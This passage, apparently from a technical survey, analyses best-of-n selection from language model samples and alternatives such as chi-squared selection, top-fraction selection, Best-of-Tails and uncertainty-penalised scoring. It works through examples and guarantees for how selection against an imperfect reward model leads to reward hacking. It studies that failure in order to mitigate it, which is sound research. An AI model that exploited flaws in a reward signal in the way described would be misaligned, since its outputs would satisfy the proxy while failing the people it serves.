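2. Find the τ for which max(0, score − τ)/β averages 1 over these n responses.
3. Draw n new responses and consider them in order. Accept each one with probability max(0, score − τ)/(R − τ), and return the first one accepted.
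4. If this produces no acceptance, draw one more response and return it.

Step 2 needs only a sorted list. Starting with all n responses, compute

τ = (sum of the remaining scores/n − β) / (share of responses remaining)

If the lowest remaining score is not above τ, remove that response and compute τ again.

Step 3 is a standard technique called rejection sampling. The probability of drawing and accepting a particular response is proportional to its probability under the target distribution, so the accepted responses follow that distribution.

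In their experiments, Huang and colleagues simplified this procedure. They used the same n responses for both batches and returned the best-of-n choice if no response was accepted.

### An example with five responses

This example adds a fifth response, with a score of 0.4, to Lambert's four. The true rewards are again invented. We set β = 0.1 and R = 1.

With all five responses, τ is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The lowest score, 0.2, is below this, so we remove that response. τ is then (0.46 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.45, so we also remove the response with a score of 0.4. This raises τ to (0.38 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.467. All three remaining scores are higher, so this is the threshold.

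| Score | True reward | w | Target probability | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 7% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 27% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.33 | 67% | 63% |

The average true reward under the target probabilities is 0.47, compared with 0.40 for best-of-5 and 0.50 for a random choice. With β = 0.3 the threshold drops to 0.2 and the average rises to 0.53. With β at or below 0.04, only the top-scoring response remains, as in best-of-5.

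Five draws are too few for rejection sampling in this case. If we reuse the five responses, we have a 26% chance of accepting none of them. On average, a draw is accepted with probability 19%, so rejection sampling needs about 5.3 draws per acceptance.

### The rule in the running example

If we use quantiles as scores in the running example, where the top-scoring 5% of responses are worthless, then for β up to 0.5 the threshold is

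τ = 1 − √(2β)

For β = 0.125 this is 0.5, so w is 8(u − 0.5) above the median and zero below it. This is the same as drawing two random responses from the top half and returning the better one. With an unlimited number of samples, the average true reward is

∫ 8u(u − 0.5) du from 0.5 to 0.95 = 0.648

The best fixed n gives 0.619, and soft best-of-n with an unlimited pool gives at most 0.590. Like best-of-4, the chi-squared rule returns a worthless response 19% of the time. Its advantage is that it never returns a response from the bottom half, whereas best-of-4 does so 6% of the time.

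β = 0.125 is close to the best choice, and any β from 0.05 to 0.3 gives a true reward of at least 0.61. A β that is far too small still causes reward hacking. The true reward is 0.51 at β = 0.02 and 0.23 at β = 0.005, even with unlimited samples.

The next table shows how the result depends on n when β = 0.125 and the quantiles are known exactly. It includes both ways of handling a batch in which no sample is accepted.

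| n | Chance of no acceptance | True reward, falling back on a new random response | True reward, falling back on best-of-n | Ordinary best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.500 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.537 | 0.576 | 0.572 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.619 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.628 | 0.655 | 0.560 |
| 16 | 1% | 0.646 | 0.649 | 0.394 |
| 64 | under 0.1% | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.035 |

With a random fallback, the true reward rises towards 0.648. With the best-of-n fallback, it peaks at 0.655 at n = 7 and then drops slightly to the same limit. Huang and colleagues note in a footnote that if the rule starts out better than its guarantee, its performance may decline as n grows, but not below the guaranteed level. "Scaling-monotone" therefore describes the guarantee rather than the measured curve.

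### The guarantee

The guarantee compares the rule with a comparison policy that has coverage coefficient C. If n is at least a constant multiple of (R/β) log(R/(βε)), Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors,

regret ≤ √(C ε²) + βC + ε²/β

The main argument is short if we assume that τ is exact and the rule samples perfectly from its target distribution. It moves from the comparison policy to the selection rule in three parts:

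1. Replacing the true reward with the score for the comparison policy costs at most √(C ε²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
2. The target distribution maximizes the average score minus ½βW. The comparison policy's average score can therefore be higher by at most ½βC − ½βW.
3. Replacing the score with the true reward for the selection rule costs at most √(W ε²), which is never more than ½βW + ε²/(2β).

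When we add these up, the two terms with W cancel. This is the benefit of the chi-squared penalty, which matches the damage that scoring errors can do to the selected responses. What remains is

regret ≤ √(C ε²) + ½βC + ε²/(2β)

The expression is lowest at β = ε/√C, where it equals 2√(C ε²). Up to a constant factor, this is the best rate any selection rule can guarantee, and best-of-n cannot always achieve it even with the best n.

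The number of samples does not appear in the expression, so for a given β, the target distribution stays the same however many responses the rule draws. More draws only make the threshold more accurate and acceptance more likely.

In the earlier example with three responses, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, so the formula gives β = 0.0032 and guarantees a regret of at most 0.063. The actual regret is 0.004, compared with 0.007 for best-of-n at its best n. Raising β to 0.09 lowers the regret to 0.001. With β below 0.00001, the rule returns only the defective response.

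### Choosing β and the number of samples

The formula for β requires C and ε, which are usually unknown, but the true reward is less sensitive to their values than it is with the corresponding formula for n. In the running example, the formula gives β = 0.049 for the comparison policy with C = 20 and β = 0.154 for the one with C = 2. With quantile scores, the true rewards are 0.61 and 0.65, compared with 0.23 and 0.60 from the formula for n.

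With a labelled pool, we can choose β without the formula. For each candidate β, we compute the threshold and average the true rewards with weights w, then we choose the β with the highest average. This takes fewer labels than tuning a large n, because no single label has a very large weight. At β = 0.125 with quantile scores, 1,000 labels are as informative as 375 equally weighted ones. For estimating V(64), they are as informative as 31.

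Huang and colleagues suggest tuning only β and making n as large as the budget allows. At the β that gives the best guarantee, the required n is of order √C × R/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Some dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable, because any rule can fall short by about 1/n when it draws too few samples.

The constants in the proof are too large to be practical. In the three-response example, estimating the threshold to the required accuracy would take about 220,000 samples, but rejection sampling accepts a response after 42 draws on average, and within 200 draws more than 99% of the time.

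### Why KL regularization can need exponentially many samples

Replacing the chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty gives the exponentially tilted distribution, with inverse temperature λ = 1/β. Rejection sampling could also produce this distribution, but its cost depends on the largest factor by which any response becomes more likely. For the tilted distribution this factor is

e^(R/β) / average of e^(score/β)

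If nearly all responses score close to 0, the average is close to 1 and the factor is close to e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, rejection sampling may need about 22,000 draws per acceptance, compared with at most 11 under the chi-squared penalty.

The factor is at most e^(R/β), although Huang and colleagues write that it is at least this large in general. With quantile scores and β = 0.1 it is 10, so the factor becomes exponentially large when the scores are raw and high scores are rare. Soft best-of-n avoids this problem by only approximating the tilted distribution.

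A second problem remains even with unlimited computation. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in some cases no choice of β gives the KL-regularized distribution the optimal guarantee. In the three-response example, the KL version has a regret of 0.9 at β = 0.0032 (λ = 316), compared with 0.004 for the chi-squared version, although a larger β works well for both.

### Experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on the GSM8K test set, 512 problems from MATH, and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used five language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters as reference models, and Oasst, Gemma, Llama and Armo as reward models. For each prompt, they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew random subsets of up to 8,192. Jain and colleagues later used the same four reward models to test noisy selection.

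With Oasst on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of the new rule with a tuned β kept rising. The next table shows results with Phi-3-Mini as the reference model. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single response, first for best-of-8,192 and then for the new rule.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst | −5.6, 0.9 | −5.6, −0.7 | 3.3, 3.4 |
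| Gemma | 4.1, 5.6 | 7.6, 14.3 | 15.4, 18.4 |
| Llama | 12.1, 12.0 | 25.4, 24.5 | 41.7, 41.5 |
| Armo | 13.1, 12.4 | 16.2, 21.1 | 21.7, 26.7 |

The clearest difference is with Oasst on GSM8K, where the new rule turned a loss of 5.6% into a gain of 0.9%. Most of the other differences are small compared with their standard errors, which are about 1 percentage point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 5 to 6 on MMLU.

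The published results for four of the reference models contain 44 such comparisons. They show that the benefit depends on the reward model.

| Reward model | New rule higher | Best-of-n higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Armo | 4 | 7 | 0 |

The new rule's largest advantage over best-of-n and its largest disadvantage both occurred with Mistral-7B. With Oasst on MATH, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 20%, while the new rule raised it by 10%. With Armo on GSM8K, best-of-n raised accuracy by 64% and the new rule by 53%, a difference several times its standard error.

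These comparisons give the new rule an advantage, because the researchers tuned β for each combination but kept n at 8,192, when a smaller n would often have suited best-of-n better. Huang and colleagues consider the two rules about equal once n is tuned, but Sriraman and Block conclude from the same experiments that tuned best-of-n was mostly better, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. The experiments therefore support using the new rule to protect against a weak reward model when n is too large, but not to reach a higher peak.

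In further tests with Mistral-7B, a range of β values reduced the fall in accuracy, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning β. Small values also produced a slight dip in accuracy, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the best-of-n fallback. In a smaller test on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the difference between the two rules was within the noise.

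### Too cautious with a good reward model

When the reward model is reliable, the rule's protection limits the true reward it can achieve. Suppose the reward model in the running example ranked every response correctly. With β = 0.125 and quantile scores, the rule's average true reward would be 0.833 however many samples it drew. Best-of-5 would give the same value, and best-of-64 would give 0.985. A smaller β would recover most of the difference, but choosing it safely requires knowing that the reward model is good.

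*From Curiosity to Caution* calls the chi-squared rule "overly conservative in practice" because it treats every move away from the reference model as equally risky, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about the responses concerned. The paper's method, *Caution*, starts from this objection. The chi-squared rule's guarantee has to cover the worst possible placement of errors, and real errors may be less harmful. One of Huang and colleagues' checks supports this. In their plot of Armo's scores on a GSM8K problem, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring right answers, so best-of-n with a large enough n would always succeed on that problem and being conservative could only reduce accuracy.

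In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) ran separate experiments on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with the same four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. They also tested the rules on AlpacaFarm, using AlpacaRM as the true reward. The chi-squared rule resisted reward hacking, but its proxy and true rewards stopped improving early. Their analysis suggests the rule is too conservative mainly on prompts where very few responses score near the maximum.

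Some levelling off is expected because the target distribution does not depend on n. However, Hsu and colleagues also write the rule without its threshold. Their weights are proportional to the score, or to the score plus a positive constant, so every response with a positive score has a positive weight. With quantile scores, this form cannot select more strongly than best-of-2, which has a true reward of 0.572 in the running example. If their experiments used the formula as printed, the missing threshold explains at least part of the early plateau, and the original rule with a small β could have kept improving.

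### Weaker results under win rate

Sriraman and Block prove that under win rate the chi-squared rule can have a regret many times that of a rule that chooses evenly from the top fraction of responses, even when each uses its best parameter. The proof uses a rare response with an exaggerated score. We can choose values that satisfy its conditions:

| Response | Probability | Score | True reward | Win rate against a random response |
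|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | 41.0% |
| Good | 19% | 0.25 | 1 | 90.5% |
| Defective | 1% | 1 | 0 | 0.5% |

Choosing evenly from the top fifth returns the defective response 5% of the time, for a win-rate regret of 0.045 compared with always returning the good response. Even at its best setting, β = 0.0575, the chi-squared rule gives the defective response four times the weight of the good one, because the defective response scores four times as high. The rule then returns the defective response 17% of the time and has a regret of 0.157. A smaller β returns the defective response more often, and a larger one returns more ordinary responses. Best-of-n at its best setting, n = 12, has a regret of 0.136.

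This does not contradict the guarantee of Huang and colleagues. The mean squared error in the example is 0.32, which is too large for their theorem to give a useful bound. The pairwise error is only 0.02 because the scores order almost all pairs correctly.

Most of the disadvantage here comes from using raw scores. If we replace each score with the share of responses that score lower, the three values become 0, 0.8 and 0.99, and the defective response loses most of its lead. The best chi-squared rule then has a regret of 0.055, close to the 0.045 for choosing uniformly at random from the top fifth.

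## Choosing from the top fraction, and adapting to the tail of the scores

In the last example, choosing with equal probability from the top fifth of responses did better than chi-squared selection, because the defective response's chance of being chosen did not depend on how far its score was above the others. Sriraman and Block propose this as a general rule, with one parameter M that is the same for every prompt. Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, instead adjusts the selection to each prompt's scores.

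### The top-fraction rule

The rule has three steps:

1. Draw n responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Divide n by M and round up to get a whole number k.
3. Return one of the k highest-scoring responses at random, each with the same probability, breaking ties at random.

In the example with five responses, the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the true rewards are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. With M = 2, k is 3, and the rule picks from the three responses with the highest scores. Their average true reward is 0.57, compared with 0.40 for best-of-5 and 0.50 for a random choice from all five.

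Sriraman and Block derive the rule from an objective like the one behind chi-squared selection. It maximizes

average score − R × excess mass above M

Scores lie between 0 and R. The excess mass is, as before, the probability removed by capping the policy's ratio to the reference model at M. The solution follows in two steps:

- Moving a little probability onto a response whose ratio is already M raises the average score by at most R per unit of probability, and the penalty costs R per unit. Exceeding M is therefore never worthwhile.
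- With every ratio limited to M, the average score is highest if the best response gets ratio M, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens once the top 1/M of the reference model's responses all have ratio M. Everything below them gets zero.

The ideal policy therefore draws evenly from the top 1/M of the ranking, and the three-step rule approximates it with n samples. If the weight on the penalty were smaller than R, the ideal policy might exceed the cap for a response with a much higher score, and the solution would be more complicated.

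### What happens as n grows

When n is at most M, k is 1 and the rule is the same as best-of-n. When n is larger than M, k grows with n, so no response becomes more than M times as likely as under the reference model. The table shows the effect for M = 4 in the running example, where Q(u) = u up to the 95th percentile and 0 above it.

| n | k | Average proxy quantile | True reward | True reward of best-of-n |
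|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.629 | 0.613 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.641 | 0.560 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.853 | 0.658 | 0.394 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.869 | 0.674 | 0.035 |
| unlimited | – | 0.875 | 0.680 | 0 |

Best-of-n peaks at n = 4, but the top-fraction rule keeps improving because the extra samples only make the cutoff more accurate.

Because of rounding, adding a sample can slightly lower the average proxy quantile. With M = 4, a fifth sample changes the rule from best-of-4 to a random choice between the top two, and the average drops from 0.80 to 0.75. With a perfect reward model, this would lower the true reward. Choosing n as a multiple of M avoids most of the problem.

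### The win-rate guarantee

Recall that the pairwise error d measures how often the proxy and true rewards disagree about which of two random responses is better, and that E(M) is the comparison policy's excess mass above M. Sriraman and Block prove that, up to constant factors,

win-rate regret ≤ E(M) + M d + 1/n

The proof follows the one for best-of-n, with two changes. First, no policy with ratios up to M can have a proxy win rate above 1 − 1/(2M), which is what the ideal top-fraction policy achieves. The actual rule has a proxy win rate of exactly

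1 − (k + 1)/(2(n + 1))

which is at most 1/(n + 1) lower. Second, switching from the proxy to the true reward costs at most M d, whereas for best-of-n it costs up to n d. With explicit constants, the regret is at most E(M) + 2M d + 1/(n + 1).

More samples therefore only reduce the bound. With enough samples, the rule matches, up to a constant factor, the lower limit that applies to every selection rule, without the extra logarithm that appears in the result for tuned best-of-n.

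In the earlier example with three responses, a tenth of samples are good and one in 10,000 is defective but scores highest. With M = 10 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.003, compared with 0.009 for best-of-n at the n that minimizes its bound. With unlimited samples, the actual regret in average true reward is 0.0009, compared with 0.007 for best-of-n at its best n.

Sriraman and Block also state that the distribution of returned responses is within 1/n of the ideal one in total variation distance, which is too optimistic. With M = 4 and n = 64, 1/n is only 1.6%, but the rule returns a response from outside the true top quarter about 9% of the time. The guarantee still holds because these responses rank just below the cutoff and win almost as often as those above it.

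This argument depends on comparing responses with the reference model's own. If the opponent is a different model, many of its responses may score close to the cutoff, so a small error in the cutoff matters more. The 1/n term becomes √(M/n). Ignoring constants, reducing this term to 0.1 with M = 4 takes 400 samples instead of 10.

### M still has to be chosen

The guarantee contains M d where the one for best-of-n contains n d, so too large an M does harm in the same way as too large an n. The rule therefore requires tuning M instead of n. Sriraman and Block acknowledge this and expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where a guarantee that holds for large n isn't needed.

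In the running example with an unlimited pool, the average true reward for M up to 20 is

1 − 1/(2M) − 0.04875 M

This is highest at M = 1/√0.0975 ≈ 3.2, where it equals 0.688. The next table compares it with 1 − 1/(2M), the true reward for a curve that rises throughout, Q(u) = u.

| M | Running example | Rising curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.653 | 0.750 |
| 3.2 | 0.688 | 0.844 |
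| 5 | 0.656 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.463 | 0.950 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.975 |

On the running example, M = 3.2 achieves 0.688, while best-of-n achieves 0.619 at its best n. On the rising curve, the same M stays at 0.844 however many samples we draw, while best-of-6 achieves 0.857 and best-of-64 achieves 0.985. So the better rule at a given setting depends on the shape of Q.

If we can tune M and draw unlimited samples, however, the top-fraction rule does at least as well as best-of-n. Given the quantile t of the second-best response in a best-of-n run, the winner's quantile is equally likely to be anywhere between t and 1. Best-of-n is therefore the same as picking a cutoff at random and drawing uniformly from the responses above it, so V(n) is an average of top-fraction results and can't exceed the best of them. The top-fraction rule also does at least as well as any other rule that makes a response more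 likely the higher it ranks, including Best-of-Poisson and, with quantile scores, soft best-of-n and chi-squared selection.

The gain over best-of-n varies. On the rising curve with a fixed budget of n samples, the best choice is k = 1, which is best-of-n itself, so there is no gain. In the smooth example where best-of-12 and best-of-13 share the maximum, M ≈ 7.4 gives 18% more true reward than either.

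At the best M, a response at the cutoff is as good as the average response above it. If it were better, lowering the cutoff would help, and if it were worse, raising it would. In the running example, both values are 0.688. The stopping rule that returns the first response above the 69th percentile produces the same distribution with only 3.2 samples on average, but it needs each response's quantile as it arrives. The top-fraction rule instead estimates the cutoff from the pool.

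With labelled responses, one can tune M simply by averaging the true rewards of the top 1/M for several values of M and choosing the value with the highest average. With a pool of 1,000 labels, each average uses 1,000/M of them, so small values of M are much easier to assess than large ones.

Sriraman and Block's paper contains no experiments, but part of the study by Gui and colleagues in effect tests the rule. They compared the average with a random choice from the top four of 32 responses, which is the top-fraction rule with n = 32 and M = 8. M = 8 was therefore too large in the six harmful combinations on Python programs, and we can't tell this from the guarantee unless we know d.

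### Measuring how crowded the top scores are

Best-of-Tails tries to decide how strongly to select from the scores alone, separately for each prompt. Hsu and colleagues first divide the scores by their highest possible value, so that they lie between 0 and 1. They then look at each response's gap, which is 1 minus its score, and assume that

share of responses with a gap of at most g = g^(1/κ)

The tail index κ describes how concentrated the scores are near the maximum. With κ = 0.5, 1% of responses score above 0.9. With κ = 1, when scores are evenly spread, 10% do, and with κ = 3, 46% do.

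Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many responses score close to 1, the maximum possible score. The heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier instead produce occasional enormous scores.

They estimate κ with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. It uses the K highest-scoring responses and the one just below them:

estimated κ = average over the top K of ln(gap of the next response / gap of this response)

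Under the assumed formula, each of these logarithms has mean κ. In the five-response example with K = 2, the top two gaps are 0.2 and 0.4 and the next is 0.5. The logarithms are 0.92 and 0.22, so the estimate of κ is their average, 0.57.

A small K makes the estimate noisy, and a large K includes ordinary responses to which the formula may not apply, so Hsu and colleagues set K to about √n. The standard error is roughly κ/√K, which with this choice is 18% of κ for n = 1,024 and 50% for n = 16. They warn that the estimate can be unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples, or when the scores form several clusters.

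The estimate also depends on knowing the highest possible score, and many reward models have no fixed maximum. In the five-response example, raising the maximum from 1 to 2 would lower the estimate from 0.57 to 0.15 without changing the order of the responses.

### From the tail index to a selection rule

Soft best-of-n penalizes the KL divergence, and chi-squared selection penalizes the chi-squared divergence. The Tsallis divergence connects the two. If w is a response's probability ratio to the reference model, it can be written as

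Tsallis divergence = (average of w^α − 1) / (α(α − 1))

where the average is over the reference model's responses. As the order α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is the chi-squared divergence. Values in between penalize large ratios more than KL does and less than chi-squared does.

After drawing n responses and estimating κ, Best-of-Tails has three more steps:

1. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a fixed pivot.
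2. Give each response the weight (1 + (α − 1) × score/λ)^(1/(α − 1)). Here λ is the strength of the penalty, so it works in the opposite direction to the inverse temperature of soft best-of-n.
3. Return one response at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

A prompt with few scores near the maximum gets an α close to 1 and weights that grow almost exponentially, while one with many high scores gets an α close to 2 and weights that grow linearly. In their main experiments, Hsu and colleagues set κ₀ to the median estimate across prompts, so half of the prompts have an α above 1.5 and half below.

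These weights differ from the exact solution of the penalized objective, which, as with chi-squared selection, subtracts a threshold from every score so that the ratios average 1. This condition appears in the paper's appendix but not in its algorithm. The table shows how often each version returns the top-scoring response in the five-response example with λ = 0.1.

| α | Algorithm as printed | Exact solution |
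|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 77% |
| 2 | 30% | 67% |

The printed algorithm selects much more weakly once α is well above 1. Lowering λ can't fully make up for this, because as λ falls the weights approach score^(1/(α − 1)). At α = 1.5, they grow no faster than the square of the score.

### The regret argument

Hsu and colleagues justify the choice of α with an upper bound on regret. Three terms in it depend on the selection rule:

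2 exp(−n × average weight / largest weight) + ε × distortion − gain

The first term is the error from having a finite pool. In the second term, ε is the root mean squared error of the scores. Distortion is the root mean square of the weights divided by their average, and it is large when a few responses receive most of the weight. The gain is the increase in the average score.

They approximate these terms for very large and very small κ. They conclude that linear weights are safer when κ is large, because the distortion of exponential weights then grows like 1/λ², and that exponential weights are better when κ is small, because exponential weights find rare high scores more effectively.

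The approximations are inaccurate when λ is small. For κ = 10 and λ = 0.1, the formula for exponential weights gives a distortion of 3.5, but the exact value is 1.11. The next table gives exact values for λ = 0.1, with exponential weights first and linear weights second. The last column shows how small ε must be for exponential weights to have the smaller bound, leaving out the finite-pool term.

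| κ | Distortion | Gain | Exponential weights better if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.26, 1.13 | 0.353, 0.074 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2.24, 1.11 | 0.400, 0.139 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.11, 1.02 | 0.081, 0.039 | 0.46 |

This is the opposite of what Best-of-Tails assumes. With ε = 0.2, the bound favours linear weights for κ = 0.2 and exponential weights for κ = 10. When high scores are rare, exponential weights concentrate on a handful of responses, so any error in those scores has a large effect. Even exponential weights spread the probability widely when most responses score near the maximum. The finite-pool term strengthens this pattern, since at κ = 0.2 exponential weights need several thousand samples to make it small. This bound doesn't support Best-of-Tails' choice at such values of λ, though an upper bound can't show that the choice is wrong.

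### Experiments with Best-of-Tails

In the experiments mentioned in the previous section, Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails with best-of-n, soft best-of-n and their version of chi-squared selection. They tested 36 combinations of three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, three datasets (GSM8K, MATH and MMLU) and four reward models. For each question, they generated 4,096 responses, repeatedly drew subsets and averaged the results over 10 trials. In four further combinations, a small Pythia model answered 805 AlpacaFarm prompts.

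They give the accuracies only as graphs, and they describe three kinds of outcome:

- With Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model on MATH, Best-of-Tails did better than all the other rules.
- With Llama-3-3B and the Llama reward model on MMLU, it did about as well as best-of-n.
- With Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma reward model on GSM8K, it behaved like chi-squared selection and avoided the fall.

The estimates of κ varied widely between AlpacaFarm prompts, so the rule treated prompts differently. A further test varied κ₀ from 0.001 to 5, using Gemma-2-2B and the Armo reward model on GSM8K with n = 1,024. A large κ₀ made Best-of-Tails behave like soft best-of-n, and a small κ₀ made it behave like chi-squared selection. Setting κ₀ to the median worked better than either extreme.

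These results don't show that the gain comes from adapting to each prompt, because the comparisons include fixed values of α = 1 and α = 2 but nothing in between. If a fixed α = 1.5 did equally well, the Hill estimator would be unnecessary. The chi-squared baseline, as printed, also lacks its threshold, which may exaggerate the method's advantage over it.

### Whether the scores alone reveal the risk

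Best-of-Tails has the advantage of needing no labels, but the shape of the scores doesn't reliably show when strong selection is dangerous. Many high scores can mean that the prompt is easy and most responses are good, or that the reward model rewards a trait most responses share, such as a confident tone, and the scores look the same in both cases.

If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 in both the running example and the rising curve, κ is 1 in both, so Best-of-Tails uses the same α and the same weights. With α = 1.5, λ = 0.1 and an unlimited pool, the printed algorithm gives a true reward of 0.586 in the running example and 0.703 on the rising curve. Best-of-64 gives 0.035 in the running example and 0.985 on the rising curve. Strong selection is therefore right for only one of the two cases, and no statistic computed from the scores can distinguish them.

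In real data, the shape of a prompt's scores could still help predict when a reward model fails. Gui and colleagues looked for such a pattern when they tested caps on the public PPE dataset. The spread of the highest scores predicted where a cap would help with an AUC of 0.355 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.59), which is no better than guessing. Labelled accuracy among the top four responses had an AUC of 0.983.

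This is only indirect evidence against Best-of-Tails. The spread Gui and colleagues measured is not the Hill estimate, and they compared combinations of task and reward model, whereas Best-of-Tails compares prompts. The interval is wide because a cap clearly helped in only nine of their tests. They could not run Best-of-Tails because the data lacked the known maximum scores it requires. Neither paper has tested top-fraction selection against Best-of-Tails.

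A small labelled sample would allow a more direct check. One could sort the prompts by their estimated κ and find the best M separately for those with high and low values. If the best M is about the same in both groups, a single M is enough for that reward model.

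## Lowering the scores of responses the reward model may misjudge

Best-of-Tails estimates risk from the scores alone. Other methods also use the responses themselves to estimate how reliable the reward model's score is for each one. They lower the less reliable scores and return the response with the highest adjusted score. Chi-squared selection instead limits how far the whole distribution can move.

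### The adjusted score

The general form is

adjusted score = proxy reward − γ × uncertainty

where γ is a weight that the user chooses. With γ = 0 this is ordinary best-of-n. The table adds invented uncertainties to Lambert's four responses.

| Draw | Proxy reward | Uncertainty | Adjusted score, γ = 1 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
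| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Best-of-4 returns draw 3, which has a true reward of 0.4, while the adjusted score selects draw 4, which has a true reward of 0.6. Draw 3's proxy reward is 0.2 higher than draw 4's, but its uncertainty is 0.3 higher, so the adjusted score favors draw 4 once γ exceeds 0.67.

Now suppose draw 3 is an unusual but excellent response with a true reward of 0.9. Its proxy reward and uncertainty are the same as before, so the rule still rejects it, and the user loses 0.3 of true reward.

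If the uncertainty depends only on the prompt and the response, this rule is best-of-n with a different proxy reward. The formula for V(n) still holds, with quantiles based on the adjusted scores. V(n) can still fall if the responses with the highest adjusted scores are bad. In the running example, suppose that a detector flags 80% of the worthless top-scoring 5% and a random 10% of the good responses. The penalty moves every flagged response below all the unflagged ones.

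| n | Best-of-n | Best-of-n with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.701 |
| 10 | 0.517 | 0.769 |
| 64 | 0.035 | 0.490 |
| 256 | 0.000 | 0.072 |

The peak rises from 0.619 to 0.769 and moves from n = 4 to n = 10. The true reward still falls beyond n = 10, because the 1% of responses that are worthless and escape the detector have the highest scores. If the detector wrongly flags the best tenth of the good responses instead of a random tenth, the peak is only 0.692.

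### What a valid lower bound guarantees

An adjusted score is a valid lower bound if it does not exceed the response's true reward. If every adjusted score in the pool is valid, the returned response's true reward is at least the highest adjusted score, and so at least the adjusted score of the best candidate, the one with the highest true reward. The loss, meaning the difference in true reward between the best candidate and the returned response, is therefore at most the gap between the best candidate's true reward and its adjusted score. All four adjusted scores in the first table are valid. The best candidate, draw 2, has a gap of 0.3, and the actual loss is 0.1.

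Extra samples can't lower the highest adjusted score, so the guaranteed level never falls, but the true reward of the chosen response can fall. For example, a fifth response with an adjusted score and a true reward both equal to 0.55 would replace draw 4, whose true reward is 0.6.

The bound has to hold for nearly every response, because best-of-n tends to select the responses for which it fails. If it fails for 1% of responses, the pool contains at least one failure 4% of the time at n = 4, 47% at n = 64 and 99% at n = 512. None of the methods below has a proof that its adjusted scores are valid lower bounds for a real reward model.

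### Caution: using prediction error as the penalty

Yu, Wu and Block presented the method called caution at the ICLR 2026 conference, in *From Curiosity to Caution*. It measures how unfamiliar a response is by how badly a small network predicts the reward model's internal features. It has five steps:

1. Sample responses from the reference model to a set of training prompts. These responses need no labels.
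2. Run the reward model on them and record its internal features, the numbers it has computed by a chosen layer. The main experiments use the tenth layer.
3. Train a smaller network, the predictor, to output the same features from the same text.
4. For each new candidate, compute the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features. This is the uncertainty.
5. Rescale the proxy rewards and the uncertainties to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a separate set of responses, subtract the weighted uncertainty from the proxy reward, and return the response with the highest result.

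The predictor should make small errors on responses like those it learned from and larger errors on others. Caution uses this error as a penalty, whereas curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique, uses the same kind of error as a reward to encourage an agent to explore unfamiliar situations. Calculating the error takes about as much computation as scoring the response with the reward model.

A more accurate predictor can give worse results. Yu, Wu and Block found that predictors with the reward model's own architecture had about half the error of simplified ones, but gave lower best-of-n accuracy at n = 512 (78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). They suggest that a very good predictor also reconstructs the features of unusual responses, so its error no longer identifies them.

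### A theorem for a linear model

The paper's theorem represents each response as a list of numbers and makes four main assumptions:

- The numbers follow a normal distribution with mean zero.
- The true reward is a weighted sum that depends only on some "relevant" directions in the space of responses.
- The proxy reward agrees with the true reward in those directions but also gives weight to irrelevant ones.
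- The predictor learns only from responses that have no irrelevant component.

The predictor's error then approximates how far a response extends in the irrelevant directions. If the networks are large enough and γ is set correctly, caution's advantage over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(log n), and the fraction by which its true reward falls short of the best candidate's becomes negligible.

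A case with one relevant and one irrelevant direction shows why. Let the proxy reward be t + z, where t is the true reward and z is an independent error, both standard normal, and let the penalty be exactly |z|. A candidate's adjusted score is then t if z is positive and less than t if z is negative. The winner's true reward is therefore at least the highest true reward among the candidates with positive z, who make up about half of the total. With n = 64, the average true reward is at least 2.06, compared with 1.66 for best-of-n without the penalty and 2.34 for always choosing the candidate with the highest true reward.

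However, V(n) never falls in this setting, even without a penalty, because the errors are normal and independent of the true reward. The theorem shows that a penalty can increase the gain from extra samples, but not that it prevents V(n) from falling.

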